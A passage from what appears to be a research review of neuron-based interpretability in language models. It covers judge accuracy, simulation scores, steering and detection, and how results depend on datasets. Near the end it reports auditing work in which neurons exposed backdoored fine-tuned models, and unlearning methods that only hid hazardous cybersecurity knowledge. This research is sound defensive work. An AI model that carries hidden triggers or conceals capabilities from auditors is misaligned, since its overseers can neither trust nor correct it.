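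When half of the test passages activate the neuron, 95% accuracy can result from different mixes of false positives and missed activations. The mix matters when someone uses the description on ordinary text, where strong activations are rare. The last two columns give the chance that a passage picked out by the judge activates the neuron.

| The judge's errors | Neuron fires in 1% of passages | Neuron fires in 0.1% of passages |
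|---|---|---|
| Misses 10% of the activating passages, no false alarms | 100% | 100% |
| Misses 5%, false alarms on 5% of the others | 16% | 2% |
| Misses none, false alarms on 10% of the others | 9% | 1% |

The same accuracy is compatible with a nearly perfect alarm and with one that is almost always wrong.

Using random text also makes the test easier. A judge with the description "US states" would do very well on the Colorado neuron, because few random passages mention any state. Passages about Utah and Nevada would expose the mistake. The test on 200 neurons that DeepTech reported in October used near misses of this kind. With equal numbers of matching texts and near misses, its rates of 76% and 11% would give an accuracy of 82.5%. The tests differ in other ways too, including that the October one required the agents to write successful texts as well as recognise them, so random text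 probably accounts for only part of the difference. But an error rate of 17.5% is considerably higher than 5%, and it is closer to what a person relying on the descriptions should expect in a difficult case.

Tigges and colleagues' simulation test is harder to flatter. A model used the description to predict the neuron's activation token by token, in the range where the neuron is strongly active. The researchers switched the neuron off, which does some damage to the model, and then put the predicted activations in its place to see how much of the damage they repaired:

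share recovered = damage that the simulated activations repair / most damage that could be repaired

The average score was 73%. The score's denominator is a ceiling, which can be lower than the total damage from switching off the neuron. If the total damage is 10 units and the ceiling is 8, a score of 73% means the simulation repaired about 5.8 units, or 58% of the total damage.

In OpenAI's similar test of 2023, explanations with a correlation of 0.9 scored only 0.6 on the mixed excerpts. OpenAI compared its simulated neurons with a constant and had no ceiling of this kind, so one score cannot be subtracted from the other. But 0.9 was the best correlation that GPT-2's explanations reached, while the new descriptions come from a procedure meant for neurons in general, so they probably capture much more of what strong activations do.

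The router could have made some of these results look better than they are, as inneratom-ai found in two other mixture-of-experts models. inneratom-ai had not yet checked for this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and warned against assuming the same would happen, because that model's routing depends much less on which token it is handling.

### Neurons beside trained tools

Tigges and colleagues' headline figures have no counterparts for sparse features, so they show that neurons are much better units than their reputation suggests, but not whether neurons are better or worse than features. In January, Arora and colleagues compared the two on one measure and found that circuits of neurons were as small as circuits of features, but the size of a circuit doesn't measure how well anyone can describe its parts.

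Features would probably gain from the new methods too. An agent that runs experiments should describe features better than GPT-4 or Claude 2 could from a list of excerpts. Restricting the test to strong activations would also help, since features such as Bricken and colleagues' Arabic one are more specific at high activations. A fair comparison would train a dictionary on the same layers of the same model, give the same agents the same number of experiments, and test on near misses as well as random text. Until someone runs one, the 2024 results favouring features and the 2026 results favouring neurons are hard to compare, because they come from different explainers, models and tests.

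Neurons have the clear advantage of being part of the model, so analyzing them introduces no reconstruction error and no second network whose quirks might be mistaken for the model's own.

In their second post, Shone and Dunlap compared neurons with trained tools on two practical tasks, detecting harmful text and steering a model's behaviour. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons without labelled examples, using the passages that activate each neuron most, its automated description and its J-lens readings.

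The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar text, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. That gap doesn't count much against the neurons, because they were chosen without labels. Shone and Dunlap picked them by what they appeared to mean, so luck could affect the result less than in Korznikov and colleagues' probing test, where the best of tens of thousands of random features did well partly because it was selected by its score.

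Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream steered the model about as well as trained methods did. The paper describes a neuron as a steering vector that the model itself applies in certain contexts.

If neurons' effects are cleaner than their inputs, neurons should do better at steering than at detection, relative to trained tools. Steering uses only the neuron's output vector. A detector has to infer the text from the activation, so a neuron with mixed inputs, like the one for "John", will raise false alarms however clean its effect is. This explanation fits the results, but Shone and Dunlap did not establish it, since the two tasks have different competitors and are scored differently.

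### Which texts the results rest on

Four days after Tigges and colleagues' study appeared, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) objected that the study's results depend entirely on the prompts and documents behind them. The post praises the work but argues that people originally wanted to interpret models in order to understand, and preferably anticipate, harmful behaviour in situations nobody had foreseen. An explanation that works on ordinary text has not yet been tested in those situations. The post suggests judging an explanation by whether it tells you more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would.

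The post lists kinds of text worth trying:

- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, such as observations from a randomly generated process whose next step it must predict
- random words strung together
- "glitch tokens", rare tokens that make models behave strangely
- system prompts, constitutions and other documents that developers give special emphasis in training
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts

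Shone and Dunlap mention earlier evidence for this worry from Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found in 2021 that the explanation of a neuron changes with the dataset. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which deals with models of computer code, defines a reading of a neuron as a set of inputs plus a rule for turning the resulting activations into a statement about the neuron. Under this definition, changing the inputs can change the statement even though the neuron is the same.

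Its remedy is to choose the inputs more carefully. One set of programs contains the construct being studied in its proper role, and a second set contains the same token in another role. To study loops, for instance, one could compare "for" at the start of a loop with "for" in a comment. Companion constructs are matched between the two sets, while other features of the code vary as they do in real programs. A third set of ordinary code shows how the neuron normally behaves. A neuron that responds to the spelling of "for" would then no longer be mistaken for a loop detector.

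This works when researchers already have a concept in mind, but it helps less with a mode that nobody has thought of. If a neuron's second mode accounts for one in 100,000 of its strong activations, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no examples of it. Clustering then cannot find the mode, and the description will leave it out without any loss of accuracy.

Judging neurons by their effects partly answers the objection. Finding what activates a neuron requires a sample of text, but training fixes the neuron's output vector, so the neuron adds that vector to the stream on a jailbreak just as it does on a recipe. The J-lens averages over 1,000 ordinary prompts, so its list of words describes the vector's effect in ordinary contexts, and later layers might treat the same vector differently in a strange one. None of this favours sparse features, which depend on a dataset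 both when the autoencoder is trained and when someone explains the features.

Shone and Dunlap's second post does include models that behave unusually. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Some of the fine-tuned models had backdoors (hidden triggers that set off a trained behaviour), some misbehaved broadly after narrow training, and some had picked up traits from another model's apparently unrelated output. Fine-tuning mostly repurposed existing neuron functions, and the neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

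They also examined public models that had undergone "unlearning" to remove hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped to show how. In these cases the researchers did learn something from the explanations that they would not have learned from the prompts alone. But someone had trained each behaviour into the model, and the researchers had the original model for comparison. An auditor looking for a problem that arose in pretraining would not have such a model.
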